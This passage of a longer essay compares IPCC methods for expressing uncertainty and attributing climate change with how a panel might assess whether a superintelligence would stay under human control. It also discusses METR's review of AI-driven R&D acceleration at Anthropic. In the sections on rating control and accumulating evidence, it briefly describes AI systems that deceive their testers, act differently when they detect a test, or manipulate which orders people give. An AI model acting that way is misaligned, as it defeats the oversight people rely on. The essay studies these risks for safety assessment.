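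In 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. Such a speedup could make AI less safe by leaving people less time to find and fix problems. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, reading employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

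They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, because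 readers at least know where the gaps are.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This may be its most worrying finding, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Cogley could look up Kotlyakov's paper and find the year 2350 in it, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the hidden evidence.

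An author following the IPCC's rules could cite METR's published text, at least if the panel were willing to accept a blog post. The author could not cite the redacted evidence unless Anthropic let reviewers see it. Nearly 1,900 experts reviewed the 2021 climate report, and the IPCC turns few applicants away, so an engineer from a rival laboratory could sign up and ask for a copy. Anthropic would presumably refuse. A panel could restrict such material to a few reviewers who had promised secrecy, but it would give up the openness that let the InterAcademy Council find out how the glacier error happened.

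Confidential evidence can also change the meaning of what a company publishes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessment author who quoted the public report accurately would have passed on the more reassuring version,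 with no way of knowing that another existed.

### Preprints and public replication

Some AI researchers would reply that journals are the wrong standard. A preprint is available as soon as it is finished, and anyone with the skill and computing power can try to repeat the result, which journal referees seldom do. The glacier episode gives this view some support, because the 2035 date passed two rounds of formal review before scientists publicly showed it was wrong in a letter and a few blog posts.

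Scrutiny outside journals can also be severe, and few journals could have matched the speed and detail of METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. In May 2026, about three months after Anthropic published the report, METR found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

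But public scrutiny is patchy. The 2035 date was in print for a decade before anyone publicly refuted it, and Hasnain said he noticed it and let it pass. People checked it once the IPCC had made it famous, but most preprints never get that attention, and an unrepeated experiment may look as solid as one that five groups have reproduced. A panel on superintelligence could list the results its conclusion depends on and have independent teams repeat each one. The IPCC could not do this because it does no research of its own. An AI panel would therefore need a budget for experiments or a partner with laboratories.

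Replication also requires access to the model, which researchers have if anyone can download it but not if a company has never released it. METR's review was severe, but METR notes that the report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence. Sending such a report to a journal would not help, because the referees would see no more of the evidence than other readers.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly to obtain METR's full report. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence, but a panel with the IPCC's rules could cite it only if the lawmakers also let the panel's reviewers read it.

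## The missing ice sheets of 2007 and the language of confidence

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to tell governments how sure they are of each conclusion, so that "likely" means the same thing in a chapter on rainfall as in a chapter on crops. The vocabulary works well when authors know enough to estimate a probability. In 2007 they didn't know how fast the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so they left any future acceleration out of their main table of sea-level projections. Authors assessing superintelligence would know even less about the outcome that matters most.

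### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC set out the rules in a short 2010 note, partly in response to the review that followed the glacier error. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine boxes, with limited evidence and low agreement in one corner and robust evidence and high agreement in the opposite one. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

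Authors then use the grid to choose a level of confidence in the finding: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula, so two teams could give different levels to findings in the same box. Authors express probabilities on a separate scale of likelihood, and "high confidence" doesn't stand for 80% or any other probability.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
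| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who have no idea whether something will happen must not call it "about as likely as not", because that would express ignorance as a probability of roughly a half. Authors with enough information for a more exact figure should give the figure instead of a word.

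How much they may report depends on how much they know.

| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only, with no level of confidence |
| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
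| The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, if confidence is high or very high |

When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a fact without qualifiers, as they did in 2021 about human influence on the climate.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They add that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from not understanding how a system works rather than from imprecise measurement.

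Even a numerical likelihood is hard to interpret. Some statisticians treat probabilities as long-run frequencies and others as degrees of belief, and the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both kinds of statistics. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, therefore argues that the IPCC's likelihood terms fit neither reading and express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to whatever method the authors used. On this account, "very likely safe" would be a weaker claim than a 90% chance of safety.

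### How readers understand the terms

Ordinary readers don't interpret the terms as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had people read sentences from the 2007 report and put a number on each probability term. Their numbers often differed from the official ones. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Laypeople gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, taking "very likely" to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%.

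Readers did better when the sentence itself included the numerical range. Budescu (2016) recommended changes along these lines at an IPCC meeting in Oslo. Authors could also narrow the range where the data allowed, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

This misreading would do little harm in a safety assessment, since people would find "very likely safe" less reassuring than the authors intended. But specialists can make the opposite mistake and read in more confidence than was intended. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) looked at five regional assessments written by specialists to advise coastal planners. All five took their numbers from the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections without help from an IPCC author. The IPCC authors had meant that sea level had roughly a one in three chance of ending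 up outside the "likely" range. Four of the five assessments put that chance at one in ten, and none interpreted the range as intended. The IPCC was partly to blame, because it had derived the range in an unusual way and explained this in a footnote.

### Sea level in the 2007 report

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by about five metres. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge slow its flow into the ocean. If the shelves break up, the ice behind them can flow faster.

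For years the IPCC considered this a remote danger. Its reports called a rapid collapse within a century "unlikely" in 1990 and gave it a "low" likelihood in 1995. The 2001 report said that scientists now widely agreed that a major loss of this ice was "very unlikely" during the 21st century. A year later, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Computer models of ice sheets included neither the rapid collapse of a shelf nor the shelf's role in holding back the ice. Satellites and other instruments also showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models predicted.

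*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) sets out at least four choices the IPCC had for its 2007 report. It could use the models anyway and warn readers about them, publish several rough estimates made in different ways, or present its total as a probable minimum. It could also calculate the parts it understood, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assume that the ice sheets would keep flowing at about their recent rate. The IPCC chose this last option, so it made no forecast of any acceleration in the ice flow.

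The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 38 centimetres by the 2090s in its lowest emissions scenario and 26 to 59 in its highest. People usually quote this as a single range of 18 to 59 centimetres. The IPCC noted in the table's column heading that the figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below the table, it added that the upper ends would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow sped up in proportion to warming. It could not exclude larger values and knew too little to give an upper bound.

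In the full chapter, the IPCC also warned that it could not assess how likely the real sea level was to fall inside its ranges, which covered 90% of the spread in the model results. This was partly because the methods for projecting land ice had errors of unknown size. The IPCC also noted that the sea had risen faster since 1961 than its scientists could explain, which might mean that the projections were too low.

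A reader who saw only the numbers could easily think that 59 centimetres of sea-level rise was the worst case. The 2007 range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report, although scientists had become less sure about the ice. The IPCC had reduced some of the smaller uncertainties and described the biggest one in the text instead of including it in the range.

For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents to find out how this happened. They concluded that the new observations were the main cause, but that new writing teams and a new arrangement of chapters made agreement harder. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC's rules did not force the omission, because other IPCC authors had published wide ranges when they disagreed, for example on how sensitive the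 climate is to carbon dioxide.

Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC, also found no misconduct. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she says she would have included every plausible estimate, even back-of-the-envelope calculations, and would have explained clearly why the authors had become less certain since 2001.

### Consensus and extreme outcomes

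Within months, *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticized the omission. It argued that the search for consensus draws attention to the outcomes experts expect, so policymakers remember the published numbers and lose sight of more extreme possibilities. Consensus had been essential while governments doubted that climate change was real, the paper argued, but by 2007 it was more important to give them a full account of the uncertainty. For the ice sheets, the IPCC could have surveyed experts or extrapolated from past observations instead of relying on models known to be incomplete.

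An extract in Grist, an environmental magazine, describes an earlier example from ozone research. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that nearly all left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had dismissed as unimportant. Some scientists worried about the gap, but assessments played it down until 1985, when researchers reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The missing reactions turned out to explain the hole, and the models had agreed with one another partly because nearly all of them left those reactions out.

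Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report, and several colleagues called the critique misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to the warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that a warning in the text cannot make up for a number in a prominent table, because readers remember the number and often ignore the warning. They noted that people frequently quoted 59 centimetres without qualification.

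Both sides had a point. The summary contained every necessary warning, and Kopp and colleagues found that some careful users had acted on them. Britain's 2009 assessment, for instance, compared its own high-end scenario with the IPCC's range plus the extra ice. But a summary for policymakers has to work for less careful readers too.

Brysse and colleagues think the problem goes beyond one table. They argue that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists also have more to fear from a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a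 complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, told the researchers that climate scientists' best guesses were often more alarming than their reports.

Their evidence is suggestive but limited. They rely on fairly few comparisons of projections with later events, and they admit that several other causes could explain the pattern. Herrando-Pérez (2019) offers a simpler explanation: being open about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reports sound conservative. On the fact-checking site Science Feedback, the climate scientist Alexis Berg disputes the broader claim that researchers completely underestimated climate change, arguing that their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The assessment that contained the cautious sea-level table also contained the 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers, which was dramatic and wrong. Michael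 Oppenheimer is an author of most of the papers that criticise the table, so they don't independently confirm each other.

A preference for undramatic conclusions could be much more dangerous on a panel about superintelligence than on one about climate. "The system will probably work as designed" is less dramatic than "the system may kill everyone", and an author who signed the second statement would risk the ridicule that NASA met. A climate report that leaves out the worst outcomes still gives governments plenty of reasons to cut emissions, but a safety assessment that left them out would remove the main reason for the ban. The bias could also run the other way. If most authors already expected a catastrophe, they would demand extraordinary evidence before finding that superintelligence is safe.

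### Extreme outcomes in the 2021 report

By 2021 the IPCC had found a better way to present what it did not know about ice. It projected the ice sheets using several methods, each of which produced its own probability distribution for sea level. For its main projections, it reported a range wide enough to include the central two-thirds of every distribution. Those projections included only processes that the IPCC understood with at least medium confidence.

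These ranges for 2100 ran from 28–55 centimetres with very low emissions to 63–101 centimetres with very high ones, according to *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* by ICCI, a network that campaigns to protect the world's ice.

The IPCC then made a second set of projections, in which it had low confidence. It drew partly on a model in which tall cliffs of ice collapse under their own weight, and on a survey of ice-sheet experts. With very high emissions, these processes could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The *Summary for Policymakers* warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes", as RealClimate quotes it. The IPCC drew this possibility as a dashed line on the summary's main sea-level graph, so that readers would see it next to the ordinary projections.

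The IPCC calls such a possibility a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome. The name is slightly misleading, because the definition also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Kopp and colleagues, many of whom worked on the IPCC's reports, stress that this is the part that applies to the ice. The dashed line means that scientists can describe how the sea might rise that far but cannot say how likely it is.

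The IPCC also suggests that someone planning a structure that is easy to alter might use the likely range, while someone deciding on critical infrastructure should consider outcomes above it. It is too early to know whether planners will follow this advice, and Kopp and colleagues call for research on whether the new format works.

A panel on superintelligence could copy the format and put a description of how people might lose control of a system next to the expected outcome, so that readers don't overlook the worst case. But a coastal planner can build a modest wall now and raise it later if the ice speeds up, while a government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence may have no chance to correct a mistake. Under the IPCC's advice, a government with so little tolerance for risk should also consider outcomes above the likely range, and the panel would have no probability for those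 outcomes.

### What "very likely safe" would allow

Even if a panel knew enough to use the likelihood scale, a superintelligence it found "very likely" to be safe could have up to a 10% chance of failure. The limit would be 5% for "extremely likely" and 1% for "virtually certain." If failure meant human extinction, a 1% chance would equal about 80 million expected deaths. If governments approved twenty such systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%.

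Aviation regulators set much stricter limits for accidents that would kill far fewer people. American and European regulators want each type of system failure that could cause a fatal airliner crash to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. An airliner might fly 100,000 hours in its working life, so each such failure has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. The 1% chance of error that "virtually certain" allows is a hundred times larger.

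The benchmark for nuclear reactors allows a risk not far below 1% over sixty years, but of a much less severe harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, which gives a chance of about 0.6% over that period. A damaged core need not hurt anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. For a large early release of radiation, the commission's benchmark is ten times stricter, and even such a release would be a regional disaster that most of the world would survive.

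The IPCC's scale has no term for anything rarer than 1%, because it wasn't designed for safety engineering. Under the existing guidance, a number is already preferable to a word when authors have one, so a panel could simply write "less than one in a million". Justifying such a number would be difficult. Aircraft engineers sometimes get a failure rate badly wrong even though they can test components until they break and draw on a vast record of flights, and a superintelligence would have no comparable record.

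### Rating a claim about human control

If a company asked for permission to build a superintelligence, a panel might have to rate the claim "this system will remain under human control". The evidence could include tests on less capable systems, a theory of why the safety method works, and attempts by outside researchers to defeat it. All of this would be useful, but none of it would involve a superintelligence. Much of it might also depend on one assumption, for example that a system behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Tests that share this assumption are not independent lines of evidence. Under the IPCC's guidance, an honest panel would probably call the evidence limited.

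Agreement would also be low, at least if AI researchers were still as divided as in the 2023 survey. The panel could then report only "limited evidence, low agreement", the bottom corner of the grid, without giving a level of confidence or a probability.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for broad scientific consensus, which in the IPCC's terms means high agreement. But the IPCC's confidence ratings also depend on evidence, and the ice sheets show why that matters. In 2001 scientists widely agreed that West Antarctica was stable for the century, largely because they were using the same inadequate models. Six years later the IPCC declined to give any probability. Over time, AI researchers could likewise come to agree on a safety method because nobody had yet thought of how it would fail.

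The guidance lets authors give a level of confidence "when possible" if agreement is high and evidence is limited, but another rule forbids this if the thing in question is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure. Human control of a superintelligence could be all three. It is ambiguous because a system might obey every order while persuading people which orders to give. Nobody knows in detail how one would form its goals. And nobody could measure whether people would keep control of it until somebody had built it.

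The panel might try to get around this by polling experts. The guidance accepts formal surveys as a source of probabilities, so the panel could ask a hundred researchers for the chance of losing control and publish the median. But it could present the result as a likelihood only if it had high confidence in it. The IPCC's 2021 treatment of ice sheets is a discouraging precedent, since it gave low confidence to the projections that relied on an expert survey. The AI researchers would also have less evidence to draw on than the ice-sheet experts, who had spent their careers observing ice sheets.

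Splitting the claim up is more promising. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate a cause separately from its effect when one finding depends on another. A panel might have high confidence that people would keep control of a system if it never deceived its testers, but no basis for saying whether it would deceive them. Researchers would then know which question to work on next, although the panel still couldn't certify the system.

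Evidence about a machine that doesn't exist will always be limited, so someone who wants to build superintelligence could object, and be partly right, that these rules are rigged. But the IPCC also makes projections about a climate that nobody has seen, and it can do so with some confidence because it has well-tested physics and records of past climates. A theory of AI systems that had correctly predicted how several generations of them would behave might eventually provide a similar basis for confidence. Until then, the low rating would be accurate, and changing the rules to raise it would not make the system safer.

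A confidence scale would be useful even if it could not certify anything, because it would require a panel to show how good the evidence was and how far experts agreed. Without one, a panel under pressure from companies and governments could write that a system was "safe on current evidence", and readers could not tell whether this meant a hundred independent tests or just no bad news. Some scientists called the 2007 authors courageous for refusing to give a likely range for sea level when the science could not support one, but the report mistakenly printed a narrower set of numbers instead. An AI panel could also refuse to give an estimate, and leave the table empty. Under a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, this would keep the ban in force.

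## Human influence on climate, from "discernible" in 1995 to "unequivocal" in 2021

In 1990 the IPCC could not tell whether people had already changed the climate, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Anyone who hopes for a scientific consensus on superintelligence has good reason to ask how this happened. Scientists use the term attribution for establishing how much of an observed change is due to a given cause.

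### Six statements

The IPCC has made a statement about human influence in each of its six assessments.

| Year | Claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of human-caused change is unlikely "for a decade or more" | No finding yet |
| 1995 | There is "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "The balance of evidence suggests" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last fifty years | Likely |
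| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely |
| 2013 | Human activities caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | Extremely likely |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal |

In the right-hand column, the claim changed along with the confidence in it. In 1995 the IPCC said only that scientists could make out some human influence, without saying how large it was. In 2001 it named a cause, greenhouse gases, and gave a rough size. In 2013 it switched to the combined effect of all human activities, including emissions of aerosols, pollution particles that mostly cool the planet. The combined effect is easier to estimate than that of greenhouse gases alone, because the gases and the aerosols produce patterns of temperature change that are hard to tell apart. In *Detection and Attribution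 of Climate Change*, a chapter of the 2013 report, Bindoff, Stott and colleagues (2013) also rated the 2007 claim about greenhouse gases alone "very likely" again, so six years of research had not raised its rating.

The 2021 sentence uses the strongest word in the series, "unequivocal", for a fairly weak claim, which would be true even if people had caused only a tenth of the warming. The closest equivalent in 2013 is a separate finding by Bindoff and colleagues, who rated it "virtually certain" that human influence had warmed the climate system, one step below "unequivocal".

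It is harder to determine how much people have warmed the planet. In 2021 the IPCC rated it only "likely" that people had raised the global surface temperature by 0.8 to 1.3°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. The observed rise was 1.06°C. The sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by at most about 0.1°C in either direction, and natural fluctuations within the climate system by at most about 0.2°C.

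"Unequivocal" marks a statement of fact and is not a term on the likelihood scale. The draft sent to governments already said, without a rating, that human influence "has warmed the climate system". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), Luxembourg and several other countries asked for stronger wording, and the authors proposed "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia objected to the word, and India thought that confidence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the session, replied that this was a statement of fact. The delegates accepted the stronger word but narrowed the claim, naming the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the whole climate system. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) notes even firmer wording in the longer technical summary, which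 describes human influence as "an established fact".

The word "unequivocal" is hard to reconcile with a warning from Bindoff and colleagues that nobody can ever attribute a change with 100% certainty, because the climate also fluctuates by itself. Eyring, Gillett and colleagues (2021) explain in *Human Influence on the Climate System* that the word rests on the combined evidence from across the climate system, including warmer oceans, retreating glaciers and shrinking Arctic sea ice. They judged from this evidence, rather than from any single calculation, that the remaining doubt was too small to be worth expressing.

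### The Madrid session

The 1995 sentence was cautious, but governments fought over it for more than an hour. They met in Madrid that November to agree on the summary of the physical science, with 177 delegates from 96 countries, 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations. John Houghton, a British meteorologist who co-chaired the meeting, later described how Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried to weaken the text. The two countries worked closely with the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group backed by energy companies.

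The delegates first argued about studies that compared the observed pattern of warming with the pattern that models predicted. The draft summary called this evidence "more convincing", and the two countries wanted "some preliminary evidence" instead. Their wording had some basis in the draft of the underlying chapter, which also used the word "preliminary". Every other delegate who spoke thought the chapter's evidence was better than that. After an hour and a half, the delegates settled on "more convincing recent evidence" and a footnote recording the dissent, which the two countries later withdrew.

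The delegates then argued about whether to call the human influence "appreciable", "detectable", "measurable" or "discernible". The British delegate suggested "discernible" very late, and the others applauded. The meeting ended at twenty past midnight, ten minutes before the conference centre closed.

Accounts differ on how the sentence came to include "balance of evidence". The historian Spencer Weart, in *Madrid 1995*, describes the phrase as a concession to the Saudis, who found "weight" and "preponderance" too strong. Houghton quotes a draft that already contained "balance" and recalls that Saudi Arabia thought even this went too far. Either way, the delegates chose words with no probabilities attached, and "discernible" was easier to agree on because it made no claim about the size of the human influence.

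A larger threat came from Kenya's delegate, who proposed dropping the chapter on human influence. According to *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997), the chair sent the objecting countries off to revise the text with the chapter's authors. The Kenyan delegate, a trained scientist, spent hours asking about models, data and statistical tests. Saudi Arabia sent nobody, and when it objected again in the full meeting, the Kenyan said the chapter was now well written and should stay. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, sat next to the delegate in the drafting group and tells the story from memory, so some of the detail may be too neat. It is still a good example of what governments can add to an assessment. A sceptical outsider changed sides because the authors could show all of their evidence and answer questions about it.

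### The attack on Santer's chapter

Benjamin Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the lead author responsible for that chapter, Chapter 8. After Madrid, he revised it in response to comments from governments and reviewers. The report the IPCC published in June 1996 no longer contained several sentences about uncertainty from the October draft.

On 12 June the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal of a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He claimed that Santer had broken the IPCC's rules by changing the chapter after governments had accepted it, and that the changes hid the doubts of many scientists. The Global Climate Coalition had already made similar charges.

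Santer and forty colleagues replied that the rules required authors to respond to the comments they received. They wrote that about a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainties and that its main conclusion was the same as in October. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR (a university consortium for atmospheric research), reprints this reply in full because the newspaper had left out the names of the forty co-signatories. It also reprints a letter from the IPCC's leaders. The newspaper had published less than half of that letter, in which the leaders pointed out that the US government had asked the IPCC not to finalise the chapters until after Madrid. In an email that June, Santer (1996) called the criticism ironic because he had fought to include the chapter's sections on uncertainty, which overlapped with other chapters and which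 other authors had wanted to drop.

The charge of fraud was baseless, but the complaint about procedure had some merit. Edwards and Schneider found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. Santer made the changes in consultation with the other authors, and nobody outside the team reviewed the final version. This was normal practice at the IPCC, and none of the 96 governments supported Seitz's complaint. Reviewers had also examined the earlier drafts unusually closely. At a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, in July 1995, Santer had defended the new results for hours before about seventy climate scientists. Still, Edwards and Schneider thought the IPCC needed clearer rules about when a text becomes final. *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but acknowledged that the edits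 might have caused a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions.

A panel on superintelligence should expect a worse campaign than the one Santer faced. Three-quarters of the 1995 summary's paragraph on human influence consisted of caveats, yet its last sentence set off a campaign that took up most of his summer. If a panel's finding could end a ban with billions at stake for some companies, one side or the other would be suspicious of any late edit. The panel would need to finalize the text before governments voted on it, or publish every later change with a reason.

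In July 1996 the US official Tim Wirth quoted the IPCC's report at length while announcing that the United States would support binding limits on emissions. A hedged sentence was enough to justify that decision, though nobody knows how much the report influenced it. A government can reasonably act on a warning that is only somewhat more likely than not to be true, but nobody should build a superintelligence merely because the balance of evidence suggests that it is safe.

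### How the evidence grew

By 1995 the planet had warmed by about half a degree over a century, but models that included only carbon dioxide predicted about a full degree, with more warming in the northern hemisphere than in the southern. The IPCC's critics fairly objected that this did not match the measurements well. Shortly before the IPCC's 1995 report, modellers added the cooling effect of sulphate aerosols, which come mainly from burning coal and oil in the industrial north. The predicted pattern then looked much more like the observed one, and the resemblance increased over time, as expected if people were causing a growing share of the change.

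Scientists call the pattern of temperature change expected from a particular cause its fingerprint. A brighter sun would warm the surface, the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, the layer above it. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Aerosols cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere, mostly by day and especially in summer. Many causes could raise the average temperature, but few of them would produce the whole observed pattern.

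The 1995 report also needed an estimate of how far the climate drifts without any outside push. Thermometer records were too short to provide one, so the report used tree rings, glacial deposits and ice cores. These suggested that a natural warming of half a degree in a century might happen about once in a thousand years. Schneider's personal estimate was an 80 to 90% chance that natural variability was not the explanation. The fingerprint alone still had roughly a 10% chance of being a coincidence. The wording "the balance of evidence suggests" was about right for these odds.

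Over the next 26 years the observed warming roughly doubled, while natural fluctuations stayed much the same size. By 2013 Bindoff and colleagues had calculated that natural variability could explain the warming since 1951 only if models understated that variability by a factor of at least three, and they found no sign of so large an error. Eyring and colleagues could attribute warming since 1850–1900, partly because the warming was larger and partly because scientists understood the uncertainties better. Studies that used statistics instead of a climate model reached matching results.

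Some of the new evidence complicated the case. In a few of the newest models, the climate fluctuated far more than in earlier ones. In the five most variable, natural swings reached nearly half the size of the observed warming. Eyring and colleagues were not very concerned, because even in these models the natural swings had a different pattern from human-caused warming.

### Fitting the fingerprints

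To turn the comparison into numbers, researchers use regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of several patterns that best matches a set of observations. In its simplest form, the equation is:

observed temperature change = *a* × (modelled response to human influence) + *b* × (modelled response to the sun and volcanoes) + natural variability

The numbers *a* and *b* are called scaling factors. If *a* is 1, the observed response to human influence is as large as the models predict, and if it is 0.5, the response is half as large. Researchers find the values of *a* and *b* that fit best. They then repeat the calculation many times, replacing the real temperatures with stretches of simulated climate in which nothing external pushes the temperature up or down. The resulting factors cluster around zero, and their spread shows how large a factor could arise by chance.

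Detection requires a scaling factor clearly greater than zero, so that chance is a poor explanation. The IPCC explained in 2007 that for attribution, researchers also test whether the factor is consistent with one and use physical reasoning to exclude other explanations. Bindoff and colleagues also accept a factor other than one if known errors can explain the difference, but a factor of ten would suggest that the researchers had missed a cause.

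In a worked example with temperatures from 1861 to 2012, Bindoff and colleagues found that *a* was 0.9 and *b* was 0.7. Both were clearly above zero, so human and natural influences were both detectable. The scaled estimate of human-caused warming between 1951 and 2010 was 0.6 to 0.9°C.

The method works even if the models get the size of the warming wrong, as long as they get the pattern right. If a model is too sensitive to greenhouse gases, a smaller scaling factor corrects for it. But an error in the pattern that all the models shared would go unnoticed. The IPCC therefore gives its conclusions a lower likelihood than the individual studies calculate.

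### What could accumulate for AI

AI researchers could build up evidence in a similar way. They could keep a long record of how systems behave, including how they fail, and measure how much test results vary for trivial reasons, such as the wording of a question. They could also look for fingerprints. If they suspected that a certain kind of training taught systems to deceive their testers, they could predict that deception would increase with the amount of that training and appear mainly where training had rewarded it, then check how well the results fit that pattern.

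An AI panel's task would be easier than the climatologists' in one respect. Nobody can observe an Earth without human emissions, so climate attribution depends on models. An AI company can train two systems that differ in only one way and compare them. A panel might therefore need much less than thirty-one years to become confident about why existing systems fail. It could also attribute an improvement to a safety method, but a scaling factor above zero would show only that the method helped, and many failures might remain.

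### Showing an absence

Climate scientists looked for a signal in a system they could observe, after the change had begun, and the signal got stronger over time. A panel certifying a superintelligence would have to establish, before the system exists, that it will not fail. If everything goes well, the panel will have no growing signal to measure and can only add to a list of tests in which nothing went wrong.

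Failing to detect something is also weak evidence that it isn't there. Eyring and colleagues cite an estimate that aerosols cooled the planet by about 0.1 to 0.5°C between 1950 and 1980. Yet researchers who use a single model to separate the effect of aerosols from that of greenhouse gases often cannot distinguish the aerosol effect from zero. A safety panel that treated "not detected" as "absent" could overlook a real danger.

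Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has not failed in any trial. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

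After 1,000 clean trials, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, however, the next 1,000 uses would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. To lower the bound to one in a million, researchers would need three million clean trials. A bound of 0.3% might be enough for harmless errors, since people could fix the system after the first failure, but they would not get that chance after an irreversible loss of control.

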